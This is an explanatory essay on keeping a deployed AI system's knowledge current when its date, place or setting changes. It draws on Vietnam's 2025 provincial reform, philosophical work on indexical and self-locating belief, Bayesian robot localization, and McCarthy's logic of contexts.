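# Updating what a deployed AI system knows when its date, place or setting changes

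## What changes when a system's context changes

A deployed AI system is one in everyday use, such as a chatbot on a company's website or a program that routes parcels. People use it after its makers have finished it, often in another place and sometimes under other laws. Its *operating context* is the date, place, rules and other circumstances in which people use it. When the context changes, some of what the system has stored or learned no longer fits. In some formal systems, correcting one entry, such as today's date, also changes every conclusion that depends on it, but this is not guaranteed in models that learn from examples.

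### The Vietnamese reform of 1 July 2025

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces (including the large cities that rank as provinces) from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts, and replaced its 10,035 communes, urban wards and townships with 3,321 bottom-level units. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), a test of language models built around the reform, uses "ward" for every bottom-level unit. Officially, the new units comprise 2,621 communes, 687 wards and 13 special zones, according to Hanoi Times.

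The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Resolution On the reorganization of provincial-level administrative divisions* (2025) merged 52 provinces, in groups of two or three, into 23 new ones and left 11 unchanged. One merger added Bình Dương and Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu to Ho Chi Minh City, which kept its name and now covers 6,772.59 square kilometres, with 14,002,598 people. Thuận Giao, a ward in Bình Dương on 30 June, was therefore a ward in Ho Chi Minh City on 1 July. A new law on local government, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Tổ chức chính quyền địa phương* (2025), also eliminated districts by providing for only two levels, province and commune.

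Suppose a delivery company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about addresses. If a customer asks which province Thuận Giao is in, the assistant should answer Bình Dương on 30 June and Ho Chi Minh City on 1 July. Written addresses change too. For example, Phường Bến Nghé, Quận 1, Thành phố Hồ Chí Minh (ward, district, city) becomes Phường Sài Gòn, Thành phố Hồ Chí Minh, which drops the district and renames the ward. The assistant must still recognize the old addresses, because customers will keep typing them. Vietnam Post, which has a database of more than 23 million addresses, built a tool that converts between old and new forms and, according to the company in the newspaper Lao Động, accepts either.

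The old ward name is not always enough to convert an address. The mapping that Phan and Nguyen assembled from official tables has 10,566 rows, each pairing an old ward with a new one. In 9,462 of them, the new ward combines several old ones, and in 1,641 of those it keeps the old ward's name but covers a different area. Another 972 rows belong to 441 old wards that the reform divided among two or more new ones. To convert the address of a house in one of those, someone has to know where in the ward the house stands. Five rows change only the ward's name or type, and 127 wards did not change (VietNamNet reports 128).

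### Three kinds of change

When a system's answer doesn't fit, the system may have been moved, the world may have changed, or the answer may never have been right. These causes look similar from the outside.

The company has run its assistant in Hanoi and now opens a depot in Huế. At the new depot, "the nearest ward office" refers to a different building, though no fact about either city has changed. Time can have the same effect. A passport that expires on 30 September is valid that day but not the next, although its printed dates and the rule about expiry have not changed.

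Thuận Giao's transfer is a change in the world. The old answer was correct until midnight, and then it wasn't.

The material on the reform also contained long-standing errors. When Phan and Nguyen checked the National Statistics Office's conversion table against the legal texts, they found three wrong codes for old wards and one missing pair, for a ward that the reform had split in two. Correcting the table did not change the wards themselves. The resolution allows for similar mistakes. If a ground survey finds that a province's area differs from the figure in the resolution, the Government is to adjust the figure and publish it.

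Asking about the past helps to tell a changed world from an old error. Thuận Giao was in Bình Dương province on 1 March 2025, and the reform is no reason to change that answer or to "correct" a contract signed that spring. A wrong ward code, however, was already wrong in March, so every record that copied it needs repair. Logicians distinguish *belief revision*, which corrects beliefs about a world that has not changed, from *belief update*, which follows a change in the world. If the assistant has only moved, its old answers are still current for Hanoi, and it will need them again if it goes back.

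How a change is sorted depends partly on how a system stores what it has. The National Assembly adopted its resolution on 12 June, and the new provincial governments took over on 1 July. A system that had stored "Thuận Giao is in Bình Dương through 30 June 2025 and in Ho Chi Minh City from 1 July" between those dates needed only the right date when the change took effect. For a system that had stored just "Thuận Giao is in Bình Dương", the transfer was a change in the world that required new information. This is most of the attraction of treating context as a single replaceable fact, because when stored facts carry dates, updating the current date is enough to account for a change in the world. However, this only works for changes that somebody has already entered, and most changes are not published in an official table three weeks in advance.

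### What an update must change and what it must leave alone

When a fact changes, the other facts that must change with it are its *dependent facts*. The facts that should stay the same are its *unchanged facts*, which researchers use as controls in experiments. A good update changes the dependent facts and preserves the unchanged ones. Doing only one of these is easy. A system that never changes anything preserves every unchanged fact, while a system that replaces old names with new ones wherever it can will correctly update many dependent facts but make the unchanged ones wrong.

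A merger changes more than the names of the places involved. Once Bình Dương is part of Ho Chi Minh City, the province of every ward in Bình Dương changes, and so do the city's area, population and neighbours. The resolution lists Lâm Đồng as bordering Ho Chi Minh City. Both names existed before the reform, but the two places did not share a border until each absorbed territory that lay between them. A system that only replaced abolished names in its records would miss the new border.

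Whether a place counts as unchanged depends on the question. Ngọc Long kept its name as a ward, but its province changed from Hà Giang to Tuyên Quang. Mù Cả, in the far north-west, kept both its name and its province, Lai Châu, but its written address no longer includes the district of Mường Tè. Mondaq's *Vietnam Provides Guidance on New Addresses Following Administrative Boundary Changes* notes that every address in the country changed at least a little.

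Surprisingly, legal documents can stay valid when administrative boundaries change. Lao Động's *Citizens do not need to change their passport after the merger* cites a National Assembly rule that documents issued before the restructuring remain valid until they expire or the law provides otherwise. According to Mondaq, companies may also keep their registration certificates and need not register a new address merely because boundaries have changed. An old address on a current certificate is therefore not an error, and an assistant updated with the new boundaries would be wrong to tell the owner to replace the certificate.

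Phan and Nguyen record further changes between 30 April and 20 September 2026. Đồng Nai, Quảng Ninh and Bắc Ninh became centrally run cities with the same names and territory, and 22 rural communes in Đồng Nai and Bắc Ninh became urban wards. An assistant fully updated on 1 July 2025 but not since would still give the right name for an address in Bắc Ninh, but it would call Bắc Ninh a province instead of a centrally run city.

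### Four steps at which an update can fail

When something changes in the world, a system must detect the change, record it, work out its consequences and act on them before it can answer correctly.

Noticing a change includes knowing when it applies. The resolution took effect on 12 June, the day it was adopted, but it kept the old provincial governments working until the new ones started on 1 July. An assistant that learned of the change in mid-June and switched at once would have given out the new addresses for more than two weeks before they were in force.

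Updating records takes work and time, even when everyone knows what has happened. On the day of the change, Thế Kỷ's *How to check the address of hometown and new permanent residence* explained how citizens could find their new addresses in VNeID, the national identity app, and added that the app's data were still being updated and that it was at times slow or unreachable.

A system can store a new fact without updating what follows from it. Suppose an assistant's records contain the line "Bình Dương has merged into Ho Chi Minh City" and a separate line that places Thuận Giao in Bình Dương. Unless some procedure combines the two, the assistant will still give the old province when asked where Thuận Giao is.

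A system can reach the right conclusion and still not use it. For example, a lookup may return Ho Chi Minh City while the program that prints the parcel label copies an address the customer saved in 2023. Sometimes the older name is the right one, since a form about a sale in 2024 may need the province as it was in 2024.

A customer who gets "Bình Dương" on 2 July cannot tell from the answer which step went wrong, and often the engineer who receives the complaint cannot either. The repair depends on which step it was, because entering the merger a second time will not fix a label printer that never reads the entry.

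### Where a language model keeps what it can answer

If the assistant is a language model, it is harder to say what counts as an "entry". A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. It calculates the probabilities using a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*. During training, developers run the model over enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Afterwards they usually *fine-tune* the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions or documents on a new subject. The weights then stay fixed until somebody trains the model again or alters them directly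 to change a chosen fact, which is called *knowledge editing*.

A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can answer from its weights alone, without documents or tools. If a model answers "Thuận Giao is in Bình Dương", it does so because its training data made those words a likely continuation. No single weight stores that sentence, and the weights that produce it also help produce many unrelated answers.

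Parametric knowledge has a *training cutoff*, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. Phan and Nguyen, citing work by Cheng and colleagues, note that the effective cutoff is often earlier than the reported one. They also note that the press covered the Vietnamese reform weeks before it began, so a model whose data end in June 2025 may have learned that 63 provinces would become 34 without seeing the lists of wards. A later cutoff helps, but the training data still include years of older text in which Bình Dương is a province, so a model may have learned both the old and new divisions. The period it assumes when a question names no date, its *default period*, then depends on how training went, and Phan and Nguyen designed their test largely to identify that period.

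The model gets other information from the *prompt*, the text it receives each time it is used. The prompt includes the user's message and, before that, the *system prompt*, in which the operator (the company that runs the assistant) gives instructions and often states the current date. Phan and Nguyen warn that the chat template, the fixed frame that software puts around a conversation, may add a date to the system prompt without the operator ever seeing it.

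The software around the model may also search a collection of documents and paste the passages it finds into the prompt. It may do the same with a *stored memory*, which is a set of notes kept from earlier conversations. On 1 July 2025 these sources could easily have conflicted. The system prompt might have given the new date, while the search returned an encyclopedia page from May, a note from March placed the customer in "Thuận Giao, Bình Dương", and the weights reflected a decade of newspapers. Different people control each source, and correcting one does not change the others.

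### Looking up the date and learning from dated text

An ordinary database shows what the model lacks. It might keep two rows for Thuận Giao:

| Ward | Province | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thuận Giao | Bình Dương | (earlier) | 30 June 2025 |
| Thuận Giao | Ho Chi Minh City | 1 July 2025 | (open) |

For each question, the program reads the clock and returns the row whose period contains today's date. When the date moves into the next row's period at midnight, the answer changes without an edit to either row. If the program builds written addresses each time from the ward, its province and the date, the addresses change too. The program can still answer questions about March 2025 by using a date in that month instead of today's. Lai Châu's rows are unaffected.

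This behaviour follows from how the program is built, and anyone can check it by reading the query. It works only if somebody has entered the second row with the right date and every part of the system uses the lookup. An address that a clerk typed into a customer's file as plain text will not update when the date changes.

A language model answering from its weights doesn't look up where Thuận Giao belongs on a given date. If the system prompt gives the date as 1 July 2025, that may make "Ho Chi Minh City" a more probable answer. Whether the effect is strong enough to change the answer depends on what the model learned in training about dates, Thuận Giao and the connection between them. Nobody can determine this by reading the weights, as they could by reading a database query, so developers have to test it question by question, on both wards that changed and wards that didn't.

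Many assistants combine a language model with a database. This gives the model access to the dated rows, but it must still call the database, pass it the right date, and write the province the database returns instead of the one its training made likely.

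## Knowledge stored relative to here and now

The table of dated rows for Thuận Giao gives the right province only because the program also reads a clock, and no extra row could replace the clock. Even if the table listed every ward in Vietnam with its province on every date from 1900 to 2100, a program without a clock could not tell a customer which province Thuận Giao is in today. Adding "Today is 1 July 2025" would solve the problem for only one day. Rewording it so that it is always true gives "1 July 2025 is 1 July 2025", which doesn't tell the program today's date.

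### "The meeting starts now"

An *indexical* is an expression or belief whose reference depends on who uses or holds it, when and where, such as "here" or "today". In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry argued that no other kind of belief can replace indexical beliefs in explaining what people do. He describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it begins at noon. The professor sits in his office until noon, then gets up and goes. His belief that the meeting begins at noon cannot explain why he moved at that moment, because he had held it all morning. He moved because he came to believe that the meeting starts *now*.

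He could have inferred it from "the meeting starts at noon" and "it is now noon". The meeting time is fixed knowledge, which he could have written down weeks before. "It is now noon" is true only briefly, but he can combine it with everything else he knows about noon. If a parcel is due at noon and a shop closes then, he can also infer that he should listen for the doorbell and that it is too late to go to the shop.

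Perry tries replacing the indexical with other descriptions, and each time the explanation still needs an indexical. In his best-known case, he follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and stops when he realizes that he is that shopper. Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". He points out that believing "de Gaulle is making a mess" would explain it just as well for a man who thought he was de Gaulle.

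Making the truth of a sentence relative to a person and a time does not help. Perry imagines that the professor, who does research on indexicals, has written "My meeting starts now" on the board and believes that this sentence is true for him at noon. He has believed this for hours, and at noon the belief still gives him no reason to leave his chair.

Another of Perry's examples is a man who wrote a hiking guide and is lost in the wilderness it covers. He knows every trail but not whether the lake in front of him is Gilmore Lake. He would give the same answers to a true-or-false test on the guidebook before and after working out where he was. Only his answer to a statement such as "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me" would change. Likewise, asking a deployed system which province Thuận Giao was in on 2 July 2025 tests its stored facts, but not whether it has the right current date.

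Perry concludes that a *belief state* is different from what someone believes by being in it. Professors who are all ready to say "the meeting is starting now" share a belief state that sends them down the hall, although they have different meetings in mind. To keep believing that a meeting starts at noon, a professor has to move from "the meeting will begin" to "it is beginning" to "it has begun", and the right response changes from preparing to leaving to apologizing. Rip Van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years, wakes up in the same belief states he fell asleep in, so he falsely believes that he is a young man. A stored record that contains an indexical, such as "now", can also become a different claim without anyone editing it.

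### Character, content and centred worlds

David Kaplan, another philosopher, gave the standard formal account of indexical words. Each expression has a *character*, which is a function from contexts to *contents*. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I am*, describes a context as an agent, a location, a time and the circumstances there. For a context *c*:

- now(*c*) = the time of *c*
- here(*c*) = the location of *c*
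- I(*c*) = the agent of *c*

An ordinary date has a constant character, meaning that it has the same content in every context. At noon, "the meeting starts now" and "the meeting starts at noon" have the same content but different characters, and the professor's behavior changes with the character. "The nearest ward office" has the same character in Hanoi and Huế but a different content in each city.

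Applying a character requires choosing the right context, and the right context for a stored sentence is not always obvious. The computer scientist Haythem Ismail, in *Now*, contrasts someone at a window who says "It is now raining" with a note on a door that reads "I am not in now". In the first, "now" means the time of speaking, but in the second it means whatever time somebody reads the note. Both kinds can turn up in a delivery company's files, and a program that treats them alike will get one of them wrong. If a customer wrote "I live in Huế now" in March, "now" means March, but in the instruction "deliver if the shop is open now", it means the time of delivery.

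Philosophers often represent what someone believes as the set of *possible worlds*, or complete ways that everything could be, in which the belief is true. David Lewis argued against this picture with an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022). Two gods know exactly which world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. They already know every fact about their world, so they must lack some other kind of knowledge.

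Lewis's answer was the *centred world*, usually a triple ⟨*w*, *t*, *i*⟩ of a world, a time and an individual, where the time and the individual form the centre. "It is noon" is the set of all triples in which *t* is noon. A belief such as "Hanoi is in Vietnam" does not depend on the centre, so within a given world it is true at every centre or at none. The centre works like the "you are here" arrow on a map, and the gods have the whole map without the arrow.

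Some philosophers doubt that these examples show anything special. According to the encyclopedia, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever retell the supermarket story with someone who is looking for Clark Kent without realizing that Kent is Superman. They take this to suggest that Perry's cases are the familiar puzzle of one thing under two names. They also explain differences in how people act by differences in what they are able to do. If Mike's trousers are on fire, Mike and his friend may both want Mike to drop and roll, but only Mike can do it directly.

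Ability does not seem to be enough for the professor. If his watch has stopped at half past eleven, he is still able to leave at noon, but he misses the meeting. Cappelen and Dever could reply that he has failed to connect two names for the same time, "noon" and "now". Even so, a program would still have the practical task of keeping "now" matched to the right time.

The case for doing without "I" is stronger. Ismail argues that a single agent's private internal language can use an ordinary constant instead, because "I" always refers to that agent. A constant won't work for "now", because thinking takes time and the time "now" refers to changes from one moment of thought to the next.

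### Reaching for an object and finding it on a map

Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque built a logic in which robots can have indexical knowledge. In *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (1990), they warn that a theory that ignores a robot's point of view will overstate how much the robot must know to act. To pick up a cup, a robot doesn't need to know which cup it is or where in the building the cup is. If the cup is 40 centimetres ahead and 10 to the left, the arm needs the same movement wherever the robot is. In *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (1995), they conclude that action generally requires indexical knowledge rather than objective knowledge.

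Perception also supplies knowledge relative to here and now. In *Integrating centred information* (2026), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that he can see that there is a red wall about a metre ahead, but not that Wolfgang Schwarz is a metre from a red wall at a certain time on 22 January. This is because the light-sensitive cells in an eye respond the same way wherever and whenever light hits them.

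However, relative positions go out of date whenever the robot moves. If it turns 90 degrees to the left, the cup is 10 centimetres ahead and 40 to the right, and the relative position of everything else in the room changes too. The cup's position on a floor plan stays the same, which makes the plan easy to keep correct, but the robot cannot guide its arm using the plan alone.

Using a map therefore requires a link between the two kinds of position, and Lespérance and Levesque include map navigation among their examples for this reason. The link is ordinary geometry. If an object is at *q* on the map, and the robot is at *p* with heading *θ*, then

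relative position of the object = *R*(−*θ*)(*q* − *p*)

where *R*(−*θ*) is a rotation that undoes the robot's heading. When the robot moves, the program changes *p* and *θ* and can then calculate the new relative position of every object on the map. The entries for the objects stay as they were.

Lespérance and Levesque suggest a similar arrangement for time, in a passage that Ismail quotes. A robot's records might contain "it is raining now" and "the door is open now", and editing every such sentence whenever the time changes would take a lot of work. They propose replacing each "now" with a new constant, say *t*₁₇, and adding the statement now = *t*₁₇. As time passes, "only this single assertion need be updated". The other sentences remain a correct record of conditions at *t*₁₇.

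Updating the clock keeps the robot from treating an old observation as current, but it does not establish whether it is still raining at *t*₁₈. The robot still needs either to look again or to have a rule about how long rain lasts.

A plan can keep the word "now", because in a plan it should refer to the time when the robot carries the plan out. Ismail's example is a plan to cross a street if the walk light is on now and otherwise do nothing. The same plan works every time without edits.

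Ismail likes that only one assertion has to change, but sees a problem. From "it is raining at *t*₁₇" and "now = *t*₁₇", ordinary logic derives "it is raining now". If the program stores that conclusion, changing the assertion will not remove it, which is the same problem as with the address that a clerk typed into a customer's file as plain text. The program must therefore block such conclusions or find and delete them later, and this extra work offsets some of the benefit of changing only one assertion.

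Another approach, active logic, advances the time with each step of reasoning by replacing Now(*i*) with Now(*i* + 1). Ismail objects that because these times are whole numbers, the system cannot later record that something happened between two consecutive steps. He instead proposes moving "now" out of the language of stored knowledge and into a lower layer of the program, which handles perception and movement. Reasoning then draws on both layers.

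### Why time is harder than place

When a robot moves through space, there is usually some trace, such as a command to the wheels or a different view, but time passes even if the robot stays still and nothing happens. Someone who is certain on Sunday evening that today is Sunday should have given up that belief by Monday morning, even in a closed room with no newspaper.

The standard rule for changing degrees of belief cannot produce this result. In Bayesian theory, a degree of belief is a probability between 0 and 1. When a person learns *E*, the rule of *conditionalization* gives a new probability to any claim *A*:

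*P*new(*A*) = *P*old(*A* | *E*) = *P*old(*A* and *E*) / *P*old(*E*)

If *P*old(*A*) is 1, "*A* and *E*" is exactly as probable as *E*, so the fraction is 1 whatever *E* is. If *P*old(*A*) is 0, the fraction is always 0. The encyclopedia applies this to Perry's professor. At half past eleven he is certain that it is not noon, and conditionalization can never make him less certain, so he never goes to his meeting. If he tries to learn "it is now noon", the formula divides by zero.

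Being slightly less certain of the day avoids the arithmetical problem, but conditionalization still gives the wrong explanation of what has happened. Suppose a woman is 99 per cent sure on Sunday evening that it is Sunday. She also thinks that, if it is really Monday, she must have missed a deadline on Sunday. The next morning she sees Monday's newspaper. Conditionalization treats the paper as evidence that she had the day wrong the evening before, so it raises her probability of having missed the deadline, even though she had the day right and met the deadline. Namjoong Kim showed, in work that the encyclopedia cites, that Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, which allows for uncertain evidence, does no better here.

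Conditionalization works for questions with fixed answers, such as the atomic number of lead, but it is not enough on its own when the answer changes while the evidence is coming in.

### Carrying old beliefs forward

Most of the proposed repairs specify how a belief held at one time corresponds to a belief held later. The encyclopedia sorts them into three families. Take someone who is 70 per cent sure on Wednesday that it is raining today:

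- *Recentring* changes the indexical. On Thursday, "it rained yesterday" gets the 70 per cent that "it is raining today" had on Wednesday. Kim proposed a rule of this type.
- *Decentring* carries over only claims without indexicals, such as "it rains on Wednesday", and works out the rest from them. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Meacham took this approach.
- *Restriction*, in Michael Titelbaum's version, carries over any claim that the person is certain will not switch between true and false in the meantime.

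The dated rows for Thuận Giao follow the decentring pattern. This pattern can fail when a person has lost track of the date, because they may have no dated version of the belief to carry over. Robert Stalnaker and Sarah Moss developed variants that use "it rains on that day" instead, so the person must keep track of a particular day but need not know its date.

Schwarz, in *Changing minds in a changing world* (2012), combines conditionalization with a *shift*, which moves the centre of every possibility forward to the next point at which information arrives. In a blog post he writes the rule as

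*P*₂(*A*) = *P*₁(+*A* | +*E*)

where +*A* means that *A* will be true at that next point. If someone is certain on Sunday evening that the next information will come on Monday morning, then *P*₁(+"it is Monday") is already 1. In the morning "it is Monday" has probability 1 and "it is Sunday" has probability 0. A certainty has disappeared without any evidence against it, because the earlier beliefs already included an expectation about the passage of time.

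How far to shift is a separate problem. Under some rules, the person waits until the later time and uses her sense of how much time has passed. Schwarz, in *Belief update*, calls these "pulling" accounts and argues against them with an example. A patient about to enter a medically induced coma is 90 per cent confident that it will last a week and 10 per cent that it will last a day. She knows that however long it lasts, she will wake feeling as if only a day or two has passed. Since she expected that feeling either way, she should ignore it and remain 90 per cent confident that the coma lasted a week.

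Suppose that when she wakes, her sense of time suggests a 90 per cent chance that one day has passed and a 1 per cent chance that a week has. A pulling account multiplies these figures by her earlier ones. The week gets 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the day gets 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so she ends up favouring a day by about ten to one. Schwarz's own "pushing" account moves each possibility forward by the amount of time that passes in it, then treats her sense of time as ordinary evidence. On this account, her confidence in the week stays at 90 per cent.

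A deeper disagreement is over whether earlier beliefs should count at all. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz doubts that he and Meacham, who reached the same rule, have convinced anyone. He attributes this to a common view that people should fit their beliefs to their present evidence, with past beliefs relevant only as part of that evidence. Rules of this kind start each time from a probability distribution that precedes any evidence, often called an *ur-prior*, and condition it on everything the person now has as evidence. Because they do not start from yesterday's beliefs, they can revise something the person was certain of yesterday. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, finds that different authors mean different things by such a rule and use it to solve different problems.

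Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, replies with an example. You start building an exact copy of yourself and your surroundings on Monday and finish on Friday. The copy has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. If your beliefs should depend only on your present evidence, and that evidence favours neither location, you should now be unsure whether you are the copy, and so whether you ever went to school. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are the original, since you knew all week that the copy would exist and learned nothing unexpected.

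He adds an argument from betting. On Monday you pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if you once went to school. By Saturday you think there is only an even chance that you did, and you sell the ticket for $0.60. You have lost $0.30, and you could have predicted that loss from the start.

Defenders of present evidence can deny that the copy has the same evidence, but Schwarz answers that a person's evidence would then have to reveal facts about their possibly distant past. He also grants that his examples are far-fetched and that the view he attacks may give sensible results in ordinary life. Bradley (2011), in *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization*, rejects the search for new rules when only time has passed. He argues that, in an important range of cases, learning what time it is should not change beliefs about permanent facts. This is a useful condition on any clock update, but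 it does not alone explain how the belief about the time should change.

### How a robot keeps track of its position

Robot designers have a working method for carrying old estimates forward. A robot that moves around a building has a fixed map *m* and a probability for each position *x* where it might be. The general algorithm, called a *Bayes filter*, updates these probabilities in two steps.

The *predict* step accounts for movement. If *u* is the latest movement command, such as "go one metre forward", then

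predicted(*x*) = Σ *P*(*x* | *x*′, *u*) × old(*x*′), summed over all earlier positions *x*′

For each place where the robot might have been, the program calculates how likely the command was to take it from there to *x*, and adds up the results. Wheels slip, so the probability usually spreads out a little.

The *correct* step uses a sensor reading *z*:

new(*x*) = *η* × *P*(*z* | *x*, *m*) × predicted(*x*)

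The middle term is the chance of getting that reading at *x*, according to the map. The number *η* rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The correction step is conditionalization. The predict step corresponds to Schwarz's shift, and it can lower a certainty without any sensor reading. If a robot is certain that it is at position 1 and then reliably moves one place to the right, the probability it assigns to being at position 1 falls from 1 to 0. The philosophical dispute also has a counterpart here, because a program could ignore the old estimate and use only the latest reading. Such a program would never be stuck with an outdated estimate, but it could not use the robot's route to tell apart two identical doors in a corridor.

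### The kidnapped robot

The predict step fails if somebody picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere. Its wheels have not turned, so the program has no record of the move. Roboticists call this the *kidnapped-robot problem*.

For example, a robot might be at position 2 in a corridor with three positions and doors at 1 and 3. Its probabilities of being at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Somebody then carries it to position 1. Its sensor reports a door with probability 0.9 when there is one and 0.2 when there isn't.

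The sensor now reports a door. Multiplying each old probability by the chance of that reading gives 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for position 1, 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18 for position 2, and 0.045 for position 3. These products add up to 0.27, and dividing each by 0.27 gives the new probabilities. If the sensor reports a door a second time, the same calculation starts from these new probabilities.

| | Position 1 (door) | Position 2 (no door) | Position 3 (door) |
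|---|---|---|---|
| Before the readings | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| After one door reading | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| After two door readings | 0.346 | 0.308 | 0.346 |

After one reading, the program still favours the old position by four to one, but after two, that position is the least likely of the three. More door readings would lower its probability further, but could never distinguish position 1 from position 3, because the sensor behaves identically at both.

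The robot has to move to tell them apart. Suppose it tries to go one place to the right, and a wall keeps it at position 3 if it is already there. The predict step gives probabilities of 0, 0.346 and 0.654 for positions 1, 2 and 3. The sensor then reports no door, which has a probability of 0.8 at position 2 and 0.1 at position 3. The correct step now gives a probability of 0.809 to position 2, where the robot actually is.

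The robot recovered because the program had kept some probability on unlikely positions. If the program had started with a probability of exactly 1 on position 2, the products after a door reading would have been 0, 0.2 and 0, which rescale to 0, 1 and 0. Even a thousand door readings would give the same result, which is the professor's problem with a place instead of a time.

Designers can prevent it by building a small chance of kidnapping into the predict step. If the program moves a probability of 0.01 from position 2 to each of the others, every door reading multiplies the odds of position 1 against position 2 by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The two are almost level after three readings, and after four, position 1 is ahead by about four to one. However, a run of false readings will occasionally mislead a robot that hasn't moved. The calculation assumes that the sensor's mistakes are independent.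 If a cupboard at position 2 looks like a door, the sensor may make the same mistake every time, and repeated readings will add much less information than the formula implies.

This works because the map is separate from the robot's position. Carrying the robot down the corridor does not move the doors, so the map stays correct and the program only has to revise three probabilities to use it again. Only experiments can settle whether a language model contains a comparable estimate of the current year, separate from its other knowledge.

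A change to the building can produce the same readings as a kidnapping. Suppose nobody moves the robot, but a builder puts a door at position 2. The sensor detects a door twice, and the program, still using the old map, again arrives at 0.346, 0.308 and 0.346. It now gives the correct position a lower probability, because the algorithm can revise only its estimate of the position and the error is in the map. Some programs estimate the map and the position together, but they need a way to determine which of the two an unexpected reading should change.

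The Vietnamese reform changed the map. On 1 July 2025, a phone in Thuận Giao had the same coordinates as the night before, but those coordinates were now in a different province. A program that could update only its position would have had to treat the first official notice headed "Ho Chi Minh City" as a sign that the phone had left Bình Dương.

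## Knowledge labelled by context

A program that can revise only its own position has to assume that its map is true in all circumstances. A program can instead store each statement with the circumstances in which it is true. The dated table does this for provinces by giving every row a first and a last day. In the 1980s, researchers who wanted programs to reason in logic began trying to do this for anything a program might know and for every kind of circumstance.

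### Truth in a context

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1993), in *Notes on Formalizing Context*, treats contexts as objects that a program can name and reason about. His basic formula is

ist(*c*, *p*)

which means that the proposition *p* is true in the context *c*. In the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes is a detective. In the context of American legal history, Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice. A program can store both statements without contradiction, because each holds only in its own context.

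A companion expression, value(*c*, *t*), stands for the value of a term *t* in context *c*. The value of "the number of Holmes's wives" is 0 in the stories, where Holmes is the detective, and 1 in legal history, where he is the judge. A term may have no value in some contexts. "The maiden name of Holmes's mother" has the value Jackson in legal history but no value in the stories. "The district of Mù Cả" had the value Mường Tè until 30 June 2025 and has had none since.

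In McCarthy's scheme, a program that has stored ist(*c*, *p*) can *enter* the context *c*, write *p* without the label and reason from it in ordinary logic. When it *leaves* with a conclusion *q*, it puts the label back and stores ist(*c*, *q*). Mathematicians do much the same when they say "suppose *c*", derive *q*, and conclude "if *c*, then *q*".

His worked example is a small theory of toy blocks. It contains the rule that if *x* is on *y*, then *x* is above *y*, and it does not mention time. Another part of the program keeps track of blocks as they move, so its formulas have a third term for the situation, as in on(*x*, *y*, *s*). A *lifting rule*, which says how a statement true in one context carries over to another, connects the two:

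on(*x*, *y*, *s*) if and only if ist(*c*(*s*), on(*x*, *y*))

Here *c*(*s*) is the context of situation *s*. Suppose block A is on block B in situation S0. The lifting rule gives ist(*c*(S0), on(A, B)). The program enters *c*(S0), where it has on(A, B) and the rule about "above", which a second lifting rule makes available in every situation. It infers above(A, B), leaves the context, and adds the situation back as a term to get above(A, B, S0). The rule's author can therefore write the rule about "above" once, without thinking about time, and the program can use it at any time.

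Lifting a statement from one context to another sometimes requires rewording it. *The Use of Situation Theory in Context Modeling* (Akman and Surav, 1997) repeats an example from R. V. Guha, who worked on contexts at the same time as McCarthy. Fred tells Chris that he likes the flower pot to Chris's left. Chris doesn't hear, moves so that the pot is on his right, and asks Fred to say it again. To tell him the same thing, Fred now has to say that he likes the flower pot to Chris's right.

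### The reform as two contexts

Contexts can be specialized versions of other contexts, and McCarthy and Buvac (1997), in *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)*, name time, place and terminology as common ways to specialize them. Let *Old* be Vietnam's administrative division through 30 June 2025 and *New* the division from 1 July. A program could then store a small part of the reform like this:

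1. ist(*Old*, province(Thuận Giao) = Bình Dương)
2. ist(*Old*, province(Mù Cả) = Lai Châu)
3. successor(Bình Dương) = Ho Chi Minh City
4. If ist(*Old*, *p*) and *p* is not abnormal, then ist(*New*, *p*).
5. If province *x* has a successor with a different name, then every statement of the form province(*w*) = *x* is abnormal.
6. If ist(*Old*, province(*w*) = *x*) and successor(*x*) = *y*, then ist(*New*, province(*w*) = *y*).
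7. *Old* applies through 30 June 2025, and *New* applies from 1 July 2025.
8. Today is 30 June 2025.

Rule 4 carries facts from one context to another, and rule 5 blocks those with an outdated province name. Blocking alone would leave Thuận Giao without a province, so rule 6 supplies the new one. Line 8 is the *context index*, an explicit record of the current context that selects which stored knowledge applies.

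On 30 June, lines 7 and 8 select *Old*, so the program enters *Old* and finds from line 1 that Thuận Giao is in Bình Dương. At midnight the clock changes line 8 to "Today is 1 July 2025" and leaves lines 1 to 7 unchanged. Lines 7 and 8 now select *New*. Lines 3 and 5 stop rule 4 from carrying line 1 across, and rule 6 places Thuận Giao in Ho Chi Minh City. Lai Châu has no successor, so rule 4 carries line 2 across and Mù Cả stays in Lai Châu. For a question about March 2025, the program enters *Old* and gets the old answer.

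Rule 4 is a default. The program treats a statement as normal unless its knowledge implies otherwise, so a new fact can remove an old conclusion. Logicians call this *nonmonotonic* reasoning. McCarthy uses such defaults to carry statements between a general context and a more specialized one, with a separate list of exceptions for each direction.

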